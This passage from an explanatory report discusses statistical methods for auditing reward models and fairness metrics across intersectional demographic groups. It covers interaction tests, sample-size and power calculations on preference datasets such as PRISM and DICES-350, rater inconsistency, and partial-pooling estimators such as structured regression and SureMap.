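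The rule is even less reliable when answers have several dimensions, as in the study by Rahul and colleagues. In their example, a language model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to a woman than to a Hindu man, and 4 more points of depression to a Muslim. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man, farther than either attribute alone would put her. More generally, if the two attributes shift the answer by u and v, with u at least as long as v, the squared length of u + v exceeds that of u by |v|² + 2u·v. This is positive unless the shifts point strongly against each other. When the shifts have equal length, the rule flags a purely additive group whenever the angle between them is below 120°. Above 120°, the shifts partly cancel, and the rule can miss a real interaction.

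Their alternative starts with a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect but includes no interaction terms. For each combined group, they average the residuals, the parts of the answers that the regression doesn't explain, and measure the length of that average. To see what chance alone would produce, they keep the predicted answers, randomly flip the signs of the residuals, and repeat the analysis. A real interaction pushes the residuals of everyone in a group the same way, so random flips cancel it but leave the single-attribute effects in place. In the main audit, they do this 2,000 times, each time recording the largest value among all the groups after adjusting for group size. They flag a group only if its value exceeds 95% of these maxima. This is meant to keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging at least one unaffected group, at 5%.

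The significance tests in earlier audits effectively test whether identity matters at all. Rahul and colleagues represent them by shuffling the identity labels, which removes single-attribute effects along with any interaction. On 150 synthetic data sets with 738 groups each and no interactions, the old rule with shuffled labels flagged an average of 66.1 groups per data set, compared with 0.09 for the new method. The new method raised at least one false flag in 8.7% of the data sets, somewhat above the intended 5%, though its rates in larger calibration runs were between 2.6% and 7%.

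When the researchers planted interactions of known size, their method found 84% of them. The old rule found 32%, even with the sign-flipping test that had corrected its false flags. This comparison favors the new method somewhat, because the planted pattern copied interactions that the method had already detected in real answers. Much of the advantage also comes from interactions at a right angle to the additive shift. When these were small, the new method found 53% and the old rule found none. For equally small interactions along the shift, the new method found 38% and the old rule 43%. A ranking error rate is a single number, so an interaction in it cannot be at a right angle to the additive shift. An auditor of reward models should therefore expect a smaller gain in detection, but the false flags from addition would remain.

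### Rounded answers and rival methods

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 become 3. One attribute gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. Rahul and colleagues compared their method with published tests on continuous answers and on rounded ones:

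| Method | Data sets with a false flag, continuous | Data sets with a false flag, rounded | Planted interactions found, rounded | Share of flags that were correct, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues' method | 8.7% | 20.0% | 78% | 72% |
| Regression per question, robust errors | 9.3% | 99.3% | 59% | 20% |
| Regression per question, classical errors | 36.0% | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| MAIHDA, a multilevel model | not run | 96.7% | 76% | 28% |
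| PERMANOVA, a test of whole attribute pairs | not run | 73.3% | 73% | 2% |

On continuous answers, ordinary regression with robust standard errors (which allow the noise to differ between groups) avoids false flags about as well as the new method. It also finds 97% of interactions confined to a single question, compared with 53% for the new method, but only about half of its flags are correct in that case. PERMANOVA's 2% is partly due to its design, because it tests a pair of attributes such as gender and religion as a whole and can't identify which group is affected.

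The 20% figure for rounded answers leaves out flags in groups where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction, about three per data set. Under a literal reading of the study's preregistration, those flags are false, and counting them doubles the figure to 40%. Recording only ranking errors is an even coarser form of rounding, because it reduces every score gap to right or wrong, so it would be prudent to check any interaction found in ranking errors against the score gaps.

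### What the audit of 13 models found

Rahul and colleagues audited 13 open language models. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. The models rated each fictional person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. The study measured what language models attribute to the people described. It did not test reward models or collect anyone's preferences.

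On nine summary scores, the method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combined groups per model (3.0%). The old rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%), and only about nine groups were on both lists. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model, but the individual effects were small. A typical model gave queer transgender personas anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict.

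The attributes involved in the main interactions were more stable than the direction of those interactions. The lower anxiety for queer transgender personas appeared in 10 of the 13 models, but in only 5 of 12 under one rewording of the prompts and 1 of 12 under another. In a fresh sample of personas, about half of all flagged groups were flagged again. An auditor who used a single wording could easily have concluded that the effects of two identities compound or cancel when another wording would have shown otherwise.

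The researchers also made four versions of each persona in a set, changing only two labels. This confirmed the interaction for queer transgender personas in all 13 models and revealed another, between caste and class, in 12 of them. The main audit had missed the second interaction because too few personas shared each combination. Making such versions is much harder with real users, because researchers can't change a person's age or caste and ask again which answer they prefer.

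### Harm without an interaction

Users bear the whole error, whatever its source, so an auditor who tests only for interactions can miss the worst-served group. The two reward models in the first table are equally bad for users with both attributes. A test for interactions flags the first but passes the second, even though the second also makes more errors for everyone else with A or B.

This is a realistic worry, because differences between real groups seem to be mostly additive. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, analyzed 15 waves of a large American opinion survey. They expressed the opinions of people with two attributes as a weighted sum of the shifts associated with each attribute alone. The median weight on each shift was 0.95, where perfect addition would give 1. Groups also became 2.5 times as distinctive, measured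 by squared distance from the average American, as the number of shared attributes rose from one to three. A reward model that has learned only average preferences could therefore get steadily worse as attributes are added, even if the attributes don't interact. The survey covered opinions rather than choices between chatbot answers, so it is uncertain how far this applies to preference pairs.

The same study is a reason to be wary of replacing scarce annotators with simulated ones. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight language models to answer as people with two attributes, one attribute alone explained the models' errors better than the sum of both in 75% to 81% of cases. Simulated women over 65 might therefore answer much like simulated women in general, or like simulated people over 65 in general.

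Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, generated loan decisions with known biases. They found that common measures of intersectional fairness rose when they strengthened either additive bias or an interaction between attributes. They consider this a defect because legal and social theorists, following Kimberlé Crenshaw, define intersectional discrimination as something the attributes' separate effects can't explain. But it is reasonable for a measure to respond to both kinds of bias when an auditor is looking for badly served users.

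Measures of disparity can also hide severe errors in small groups. Kanubala and Valera test one, based on the work of Kearns and colleagues, that multiplies a group's gap from the overall average by the group's share of the total. In the 20%/10% example, this gives 19.6 × 2% = 0.39 points for the combined group and 3.6 × 10% = 0.36 points for everyone with B. The scores are similar even though the combined group's gap is more than five times as large, so an auditor looking for the worst-served group has to check the gap before it is weighted.

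Defenders of interaction tests can reply that the tests were not meant to find the worst-served group, and Rahul and colleagues say that their test doesn't measure harm. Comparing a group's error rate with the overall rate shows whether the model serves the group badly, while comparing it with the additive prediction shows whether the single-attribute results would have revealed this. The two comparisons can disagree in either direction. For example, a group with an error rate of 30% where addition predicts 45% has a large interaction but is better served than expected.

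The distinction also affects what a developer should do next. For the second reward model, removing the 8 points due to A and the 12 due to B would bring the combined group's error rate down to 25%, and the developer could estimate both effects from people who have only one of the attributes. The first model's error rates for those people are already normal, so evidence of the problem has to come from the 2% of users who have both attributes.

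## How many people are needed before an error can be detected

If an error affects only people who share several attributes, an auditor has to find it in those people's own judgments, and most datasets include few such people. The number needed depends on the size of the error, how many groups the auditor tests, and how similar each person's judgments are to one another. Finding enough members of a rare group to detect a moderate error can require recruiting tens of thousands of people.

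### The people in existing datasets

Three public datasets record who made each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, about 1,400 of whom then talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, for which annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, which covers safety rather than preferences. American raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was safe in each of 350 conversations.

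| | PRISM | Community Alignment | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 1,400 | 3,603 | 104 |
| Judgments | 68,371 scored answers | 233,319 comparisons | 36,400 safety ratings |
| Judgments per person | 19 comparisons (median) | 67 comparisons (median) | 350 ratings |
| Recorded attributes | age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | include age, gender, ethnicity, education and country | age, gender, race or ethnicity |

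The number of preference pairs can overstate the evidence. Verhoeven and colleagues count about 57,900 pairs in PRISM, but these come from 27,172 turns of conversation, because four scored answers make up to six pairs. If a person scored A above B and B above C, their preference for A over C already follows, so that pair adds no new information.

DICES-350 shows how small combined groups can be even when researchers plan for them. Aroyo and colleagues wanted ten raters in each of 12 groups, formed from three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same rating. Of the remaining 104, 13 were multiracial and so fell outside the four categories. That left 91 people, an average of 7.6 per group, and splitting the groups by gender would reduce the average to fewer than four.

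Some datasets can't support this kind of audit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the data that Bai and colleagues collected contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but don't separate one annotator's choices from another's. An auditor therefore can't calculate an error rate for any group of annotators, or check whether a few prolific people account for an apparent pattern. A missing attribute prevents audits of the groups it would help define. Disability isn't one of the ten attributes in PRISM, so an auditor can't use that dataset to check for errors among disabled women over 65, however many took part.

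### How combinations divide a sample

Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Suppose an auditor divides PRISM's 1,400 people by five attributes, one after another:

| Attribute added | Values | Combinations | People per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 2 | 700 |
| Age band | 3 | 6 | 233 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 24 | 58 |
| Education | 3 | 72 | 19 |
| Religion | 5 | 360 | 4 |

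These are averages, and PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, so many combinations would have fewer people. The attributes could also have more values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a European audit with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities. That makes 2,592 groups even without age, and PRISM would have about one participant for every two groups.

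A much larger sample may not help if it also brings in more combinations of attributes. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports 48 combinations among the original 123 raters of DICES-350, or an average of 2.6 people per combination. In a dataset on toxic comments, it reports 2,535 combinations among 17,172 raters. That dataset has about 140 times as many people, but an average of only 6.8 per combination.

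### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a reward model ranks the wrong answer first on 25% of preference pairs for users in general. An auditor wants to know whether the error rate is higher in one combined group, and wants to be able to detect a rate of 35%. The general rate comes from so much data that the auditor can treat it as exact. At first, assume that every pair comes from a different person.

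The observed error rate in a sample differs from the true rate by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n independent pairs. With 156 pairs and a true rate of 25%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points, of the true rate. The auditor can therefore flag the group if its observed error rate is above 31.8% or below 18.2%. This rule has a significance level of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of groups whose true error rate is the ordinary 25%.

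Power is the chance of flagging a group whose error rate really is different. If the true rate is 35%, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the 31.8% threshold lies 0.84 standard errors below the true rate. About 80% of samples will be above the threshold, so the power is 80%. A single formula combines the two requirements:

n = (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65))² / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 156

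Suppose the auditor tests 738 combined groups, the number in the audit by Rahul and colleagues. If none of them had an unusual error rate, a 5% level would still produce about 37 false flags. The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag, at or below 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007% per group. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.98, and the requirement rises to about 450 pairs per group. With 156 pairs, the power would drop from 80% to 16%.

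The Bonferroni correction is cautious, and Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) note in *GRASP* that some researchers find such corrections too restrictive because they can hide important discoveries. In their own study of DICES-350 and another dataset, they report which results are significant without correction and which remain significant after controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. An auditor who plans to follow up each flag with new data can probably tolerate some false ones.

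The next correction is for people who judge more than one pair. Someone who strongly prefers short answers will disagree with the model for the same reason again and again, so 20 pairs from one person contain less information than 20 pairs from 20 people. The design effect is the factor by which the number of pairs has to increase to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (pairs per person − 1) × correlation

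The correlation measures how similar the errors for one person are, from 0 (no more similar than errors for different people) to 1 (identical). Its value for reward models isn't known, so this example assumes 0.1. With 20 pairs per person, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The auditor therefore needs about 450 × 2.9 ≈ 1,300 pairs from 66 people.

If a group makes up 0.2% of the population, an auditor would have to recruit 33,000 people at random to expect 66 members, and would still have nearly an even chance of getting fewer. For a 95% chance of reaching 66, the auditor would need about 40,000 recruits. PRISM would contain about three members of such a group, and Community Alignment about seven.

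Instead of recruiting at random, an auditor could ask everyone a short screening question and invite only members of the group to do the full task. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. At that rate, wages for the full task would be about £350,000 for 33,000 participants and about £700 for 66. But people who join through a special channel may differ from other participants simply because of how they were recruited. This made the apparent education effect in Community Alignment hard to interpret.

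### What changes the number

Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one input and keeps 20 pairs per person:

| Audit | Pairs needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,300 | 66 |
| One group tested instead of 738 | 450 | 23 |
| Error rate of 30% in the group | 5,170 | 259 |
| Error rate of 45% in the group | 330 | 17 |
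| Correlation of 0.02 | 620 | 32 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3,030 | 152 |

Auditors can therefore detect large errors with existing datasets, provided that the group isn't too rare. In the earlier example of a 45% error rate among 2% of users, PRISM should contain about 28 people with both attributes, and the auditor needs 17. A test for an interaction would need about 23, because it must also allow for chance variation in the three comparison groups. Comparing two small groups, such as women and men over 65, requires more data. Even for a single test with independent pairs, the auditor would need about 330 pairs from each group to tell a 35% error rate from a 25% one, instead of 156 pairs from one group.

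Additional pairs from the same people soon stop helping. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, that person's judgments are worth at most ten independent pairs, however many they judge. In DICES-350, an average planned group had 7.6 people who gave about 2,660 ratings, which at the same correlation are worth only about 74 independent ones. An auditor with money for more judgments should usually spend it on more people.

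Prabhakaran and colleagues avoid guessing the correlation. They randomly reassign the raters' demographic profiles while keeping each rater's answers together, then recalculate the agreement within and between groups. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the real one. This corrects the significance test for repeated judgments, but it can't make up for having too few raters.

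Detecting an error also depends on which answers people compare. Religious users might want a chatbot to mention their faith when they write about a bereavement, but if both candidate replies are secular, their choice can't show that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included an answer with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the average to 60%.

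Choosing pairs on which errors are more likely can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a group's error rate is 75% on one-fifth of pairs, perhaps those about religion, and 25% on the rest. The group's average error rate is then 35%, and detecting the problem in a single test takes 156 independent pairs. If the auditor uses only the relevant fifth, and the error rate for other users on those pairs is also 25%, nine pairs are enough for 80% power. The auditor has to choose these pairs before seeing the results, because trying many subsets until one looks bad is another form of multiple testing.

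### Groups too small for any significant result

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme possible result could easily be due to chance. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) work out where this happens for classifiers that make favorable or unfavorable decisions about people. They compare a group's rate of favorable decisions with everyone else's. When there are at least 30 decisions of each kind both inside and outside the group, they use a test based on the standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the observed counts. The Bayesian test gives a probability distribution for the difference in rates, and they flag the group if the central 95% of that distribution excludes zero.

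The number of unfavorable decisions needed to detect an error in a small group depends on how common such decisions are overall. In a group of ten, at least six people must have received unfavorable decisions if the overall rate is 30%, eight if it is 40%, and nine if it is 50%. If 90% of all decisions are unfavorable, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since the probability of 35 rejections in a row by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is what a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. The Bayesian test is slightly more lenient in at least one case. At an overall rate of 30%, six or more unfavorable decisions out of ten occur by chance 4.7% of the time, so an exact two-sided test would require seven.

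Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), which includes this paper, defines the "resolution limit" as the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. It places groups in the "no-power zone" if even the largest possible disparity would not be statistically significant. An auditor may still be able to estimate these groups' error rates by partial pooling, which draws on data from related groups, but their own results are not enough to establish a disparity.

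For a reward model with a 25% error rate, the no-power zone is very small. If the model gets all of three independent pairs wrong, the result is significant in a single test, because the probability is 0.25³, or 1.6%. With the correction for 738 groups, eight pairs are needed. But almost no real group will have a 100% error rate, and detecting a rate of 35% took about 450 independent pairs. A group can therefore be well outside the no-power zone and still be much too small for a useful audit.

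### Training that ignores uncertain gaps

The same uncertainty causes problems for developers who try to remove disparities during training, often by adding a penalty for every gap between groups. In small groups, many gaps are noise, and correcting them makes the model less accurate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes SAFER, a method that mostly ignores gaps that chance could explain.

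The method uses a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a group's gap is 10 points and the interval runs from 3 to 17, the excess is 3 points. If the interval runs from −2 to 22, the excess is zero. During training, SAFER uses a smooth approximation of this measure, so the penalty is close to zero for uncertain gaps and grows as a gap exceeds what chance could explain. Each update treats the uncertainty as fixed so that the model can't reduce the penalty by making its estimates less certain instead of shrinking the gap. A second, very weak penalty applies to all gaps, because the main one fades as a gap nears the threshold.

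The researchers tested SAFER on five tables of personal data, used to predict outcomes such as income and loan default. The gap they measured concerns people who actually have the predicted outcome, such as a high income, and is the difference between groups in how often the model identifies them. For each method, they chose the most accurate version that at least halved the average significant excess. The last two columns give the log loss, the same measure of prediction error that reward models minimize in training:

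| Data | Groups | Training examples per group | Log loss, ordinary penalty | Log loss, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 228 | 19.9 | 0.411 | 0.383 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35 | 70.9 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| German Credit | 32 | 15.6 | 0.536 | 0.535 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 52.6 | 0.453 | 0.448 |
| ACS (health insurance) | 71 | 352.1 | 0.522 | 0.520 |

SAFER was more accurate on all five, but the improvement was large only on Adult Income. The German Credit results show why the threshold is needed. Ordinary training left an average of only 0.3 significant gaps among about 31 groups. When the researchers removed the threshold and set a strong penalty, the log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as a model that always answers 50%.

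The examples-per-group figures make the groups look smaller than they are. Each figure is the size of the training set divided by the number of groups, but the groups overlap. In the COMPAS data, each person belongs to seven groups: one each for race, sex and age, three for pairs of these attributes, and one for all three. The average group therefore has about 500 training examples, not 71. In Adult Income the average is about 300, not 20, although many of the narrowest groups are tiny.

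The researchers also had plenty of test data. For Adult Income, they trained on 4,522 people and tested on about 40,700, so they could confirm an average of 61 significant gaps. An auditor of reward models would rarely have nine times as much data for testing as for training.

The comparison also favors SAFER, because it counts only the kind of gap that SAFER tries to reduce. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertain, and SAFER then withholds the correction that would reduce it. If SAFER were applied to a reward model, it would protect accuracy for most users but might do very little for a combined group with seven members in the data. The experiments did not include reward models, so SAFER's effect on them is unknown.

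### People who contradict themselves

The calculations so far treat each recorded choice as a correct report of what the person prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this using people in PRISM who had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%). The median person's scores differed by that much in 56% of their own comparisons, so the lower overall figure must come largely from fairly consistent people with many comparisons.

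In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt and answer were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot that could easily have been different. The researchers selected these cases for their large score differences, so they don't show how often people score identical answers differently.

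This kind of noise makes real errors harder to detect. Suppose the true error rates are 25% for users in general and 35% for the group, but 10% of all choices are recorded the wrong way round. The observed rates are then 30% and 38%, because some correct predictions look wrong and some wrong ones look correct. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the worked audit needs 114 people instead of 66. The 10% is only an illustration. A difference of 15 points between two scores doesn't necessarily change which of two answers a person ranks first.

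Noise can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose the model's true error rate is 25% for everyone, but 20% of one group's choices are recorded in reverse while everyone else's are recorded correctly. That group's error rate will appear to be 35%, a gap of 10 percentage points, which is the size the auditor was looking for. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the false gap more statistically significant.

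There is some evidence against such large differences between groups. In a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and other personal traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. But 100 people are too few to say much about combined groups. An auditor can check for differences by showing raters some pairs twice, with the answers swapped, and comparing how often members of each group change their choice.

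### Whether fairness metrics lose their meaning

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the usual fairness metrics become "meaningless" for small combined groups. These metrics compare a model's accuracy in each group with its overall accuracy, and the model counts as fair if no difference exceeds some tolerance. But if a group has one person and one prediction, the model's accuracy for that group can only be 0% or 100%. With enough small groups, the model is bound to look inaccurate for some of them.

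Suppose a reward model's true error rate is 25% in each of 100 groups, and an auditor has ten independent pairs from each group. The probability that at least one group has an observed error rate of 60% or more is 86%. A metric based on the worst-served group would therefore usually indicate severe unfairness, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

An auditor can report an interval for the error rate instead of a single figure. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of 40 independent pairs from a group. The 90% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors, or about 14% to 36%. The auditor can't tell whether the true rate is 25% or 35%, but can be fairly confident that it isn't 45%. With two errors in eight pairs, the exact 90% interval is about 5% to 60%, so the auditor can still rule out an error rate of 75%.

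Himmelreich and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they propose metrics based on such intervals. They object to single estimates, and that objection doesn't show that data from small groups are useless. However, the simple formula they use fails when a small group has no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero, so eight correct predictions out of eight would seem to prove that the model is perfect. By an exact calculation, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%.

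### When an audit finds no significant difference

A result of "no significant difference" is not by itself evidence that there is no error. Suppose an auditor has seven people from a group, with 20 pairs each. With a correlation of 0.1, their 140 pairs provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If the model's error rate for the group is 35% instead of 25%, a single test will detect the difference 37% of the time. Correcting for 738 groups reduces that chance to below 2%. The auditor would therefore report no significant difference more than 98% of the time if the error exists and nearly 100% of the time if it doesn't, so the result barely helps distinguish the two cases.

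Published results can give the same false reassurance. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzes how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments of chatbot safety. One table lists an estimate of −0.002 for the interaction between race and gender among people in the "other" category of both. That looks like no effect, but the interval runs from −3.3 to 3.3, and the same row gives a 39% probability that the effect is large. The data contain too little information about these people to show whether there is an effect.

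To show that a group has no large error, an auditor has to assume that the model isn't good enough for that group until the data show otherwise. Himmelreich and colleagues call an auditor who does this a "pessimist". Under this rule, the model will usually fail the test for a group with very little data. An "optimist" assumes that the model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise. A shortage of data then works in the model's favor, so a developer could have a reason not to collect more. On the benchmark datasets that the researchers tested, however, more data tended to improve the optimist's score, partly because the models became more accurate.

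The pessimist's rule doesn't require much more data than detecting an error does. If the true error rate is 25%, showing that it is below 35% takes about 169 independent pairs, compared with 156 for detecting a rate of 35%. With 20 pairs per person, one group needs 25 people. Showing this for every group at once is much harder. If each of 738 groups had an 80% chance of passing and the results were independent, even a model with no unusual errors would have practically no chance of passing in every group.

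## Estimating error in small groups with help from larger ones

An auditor can't reliably estimate a reward model's error rate for women over 65 from only seven of them. But the same dataset may contain hundreds of younger women and hundreds of men over 65, and the model's error rates for those groups are some evidence about its rate for women over 65. Partial pooling combines a small group's own data with data from the larger groups. The resulting estimate is usually much more accurate than the small group's own average, but it can badly understate an error that appears only when the attributes are combined.

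### How partial pooling works

The auditor starts with two figures for each combined group: the error rate in the group's own pairs, and the additive prediction from its attributes' separate effects. The prediction rests on much more data, but it ignores anything specific to the combination. The pooled estimate lies between the two:

pooled estimate = prediction + w × (group's own average − prediction)

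w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own average, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the gaps between combined groups' true error rates and their predicted ones. As τ grows relative to s, the weight w rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from the prediction toward the group's own average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for the simplest case, in which every group has the same prediction.

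Suppose a reward model ranks the wrong answer first on 9 of 20 pairs from a combined group, an error rate of 45%, while the additive prediction is 27%. Each pair comes from a different person. At a true rate of 27%, s is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Assume that τ is 5 points, so that about two-thirds of combined groups have true rates within 5 points of their predictions. The weight is then 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 27 + 0.2 × 18 = 30.6%. With more pairs and the same observed rate, the estimate moves toward 45%:

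| Pairs | s | Weight on the group's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 0.2 | 30.6% |
| 80 | 5 points | 0.5 | 36.0% |
| 320 | 2.5 points | 0.8 | 41.4% |

If all 20 pairs came from one person, with a correlation of 0.1 between that person's errors, the weight would fall to 0.08 and the estimate to 28.4%.

The auditor doesn't know τ but can estimate it from all the groups together. If the measured error rates of groups with 20 pairs each typically differ from their predictions by 11.2 points, and chance alone would produce a difference of 10, then real differences account for the remaining √(11.2² − 10²), or about 5 points. With few groups, this estimate is unreliable and can even be zero, in which case each group's estimated error rate is just its prediction.

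### Letting a regression choose the interactions

Herlihy and colleagues propose a more flexible method, structured regression, and test it on hospital records of people with diabetes. A model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000, and checked how well each method estimated the model's true performance in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. One sample contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80.

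For each performance measure, such as accuracy, the regression adds up a constant, an effect for each race, age band and gender, a separate term for each of the 32 groups, and the effects of clinical factors such as recent hospital visits. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

sum over groups of (fitted value − group's own average)² / s² + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes)

This is a lasso regression, and its penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The method returns each group's own average when λ = 0 and one average for everybody when λ is very large. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression to nine-tenths of the data, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

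A group's separate term represents its interaction, and it stays in the regression only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. If the other terms stay fixed, the formula implies that the group's average must differ from its prediction by more than λs²/2. Because s² is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, a group with one-sixteenth of the data needs a gap 16 times as large. If λ is set so that a group with 320 pairs needs a gap of 2 points, a group with 20 pairs needs 32. The group in the worked example has a gap of only 18 points, so its separate term would be dropped and its estimate would be exactly the predicted 27%.

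The lasso's penalty biases its estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals around them are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso only to select terms, then fit a second regression that penalizes just the terms the lasso rejected. To get an interval, they repeatedly add reshuffled residuals to the fitted values, refit both steps, and measure the spread of the results. On the diabetes data, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than intervals based on each group's separate average.

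Structured regression was also considerably more accurate than separate averages, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler forms of pooling did about as well overall, although structured regression tended to be best for the small groups. The accuracy and interval results are averages over many groups, so they don't show how the method treats an unusual group. The data also suited pooling, since the researchers detected no differences between groups on three of the six performance measures.

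### A separate allowance for interactions

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the structured regression paper, replaces the lasso with an explicit prior, an assumption about how large each kind of effect is likely to be. For sex and age, it models a group's error rate as the sum of a shift common to everyone, a shift for sex, a shift for age band, and a shift specific to that combination. Each kind of shift has its own τ. SureMap chooses the τ values by minimizing an estimate of the total squared error, which it computes without setting any data aside. The lasso can reduce a small group's own shift to zero, whereas SureMap only shrinks it, unless the τ for combinations comes out at zero.

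In tests on the diabetes records and on census data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression, and the improvement was largest for groups with little data. On speech recognition, it did about as well as one of the simpler pooling methods. In a test with three attributes, most of the benefit came from the overall shift and the single-attribute shifts, and adding shifts for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse. This fits the evidence from opinion surveys that differences between groups are mostly additive. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data because they had no reliable true value for them, so the tests provide little evidence about very rare groups.

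SureMap can also use results from other organizations' audits. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, using the other places' results typically halved the error compared with averaging each group separately. The method needs only each group's average, its sample size and a common variance, so developers who can't share users' judgments could still share these summaries.

Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They recommend looking at confidence intervals as well.

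### Raters' judgments of safety

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* uses partial pooling to study the people who judge chatbots. Its data, which include DICES-350, contain 101,286 judgments by 252 raters in the US and India. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and 60 to 104 raters judged each conversation.

The Bayesian multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation its own starting level and pools these levels, which accounts for some raters being stricter than others. It also estimates the effects of race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the interactions of race with the other attributes. The paper reports that East Asian women called conversations unsafe less often than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, with an odds ratio of 0.47 for the interaction (95% interval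 0.23 to 0.93). South Asian women did so more often than predicted, with an odds ratio of 1.56, but the interval (0.87 to 2.83) includes 1, which would mean no interaction. Indigenous raters responded more strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters.

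The evidence is weak for another of the paper's claims, that education is clearly linked to safety judgments among Indigenous raters but not in most other groups. The claim rests on only ten Indigenous raters. The odds ratio for having at most a high school education is 3.12, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71, which allows for anything from a modest decrease in the odds to a nearly sixteenfold increase. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 94%, but six of the model's 56 interaction terms have a direction at least that certain, about as many as chance alone would produce if none of the interactions were real. The result is still a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

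Pooling did little to shrink this estimate because the model pools raters and conversations, not combinations of attributes. The interactions between attributes have a weak prior that allows very large effects. Adding these interactions left the model's predictive power roughly unchanged.

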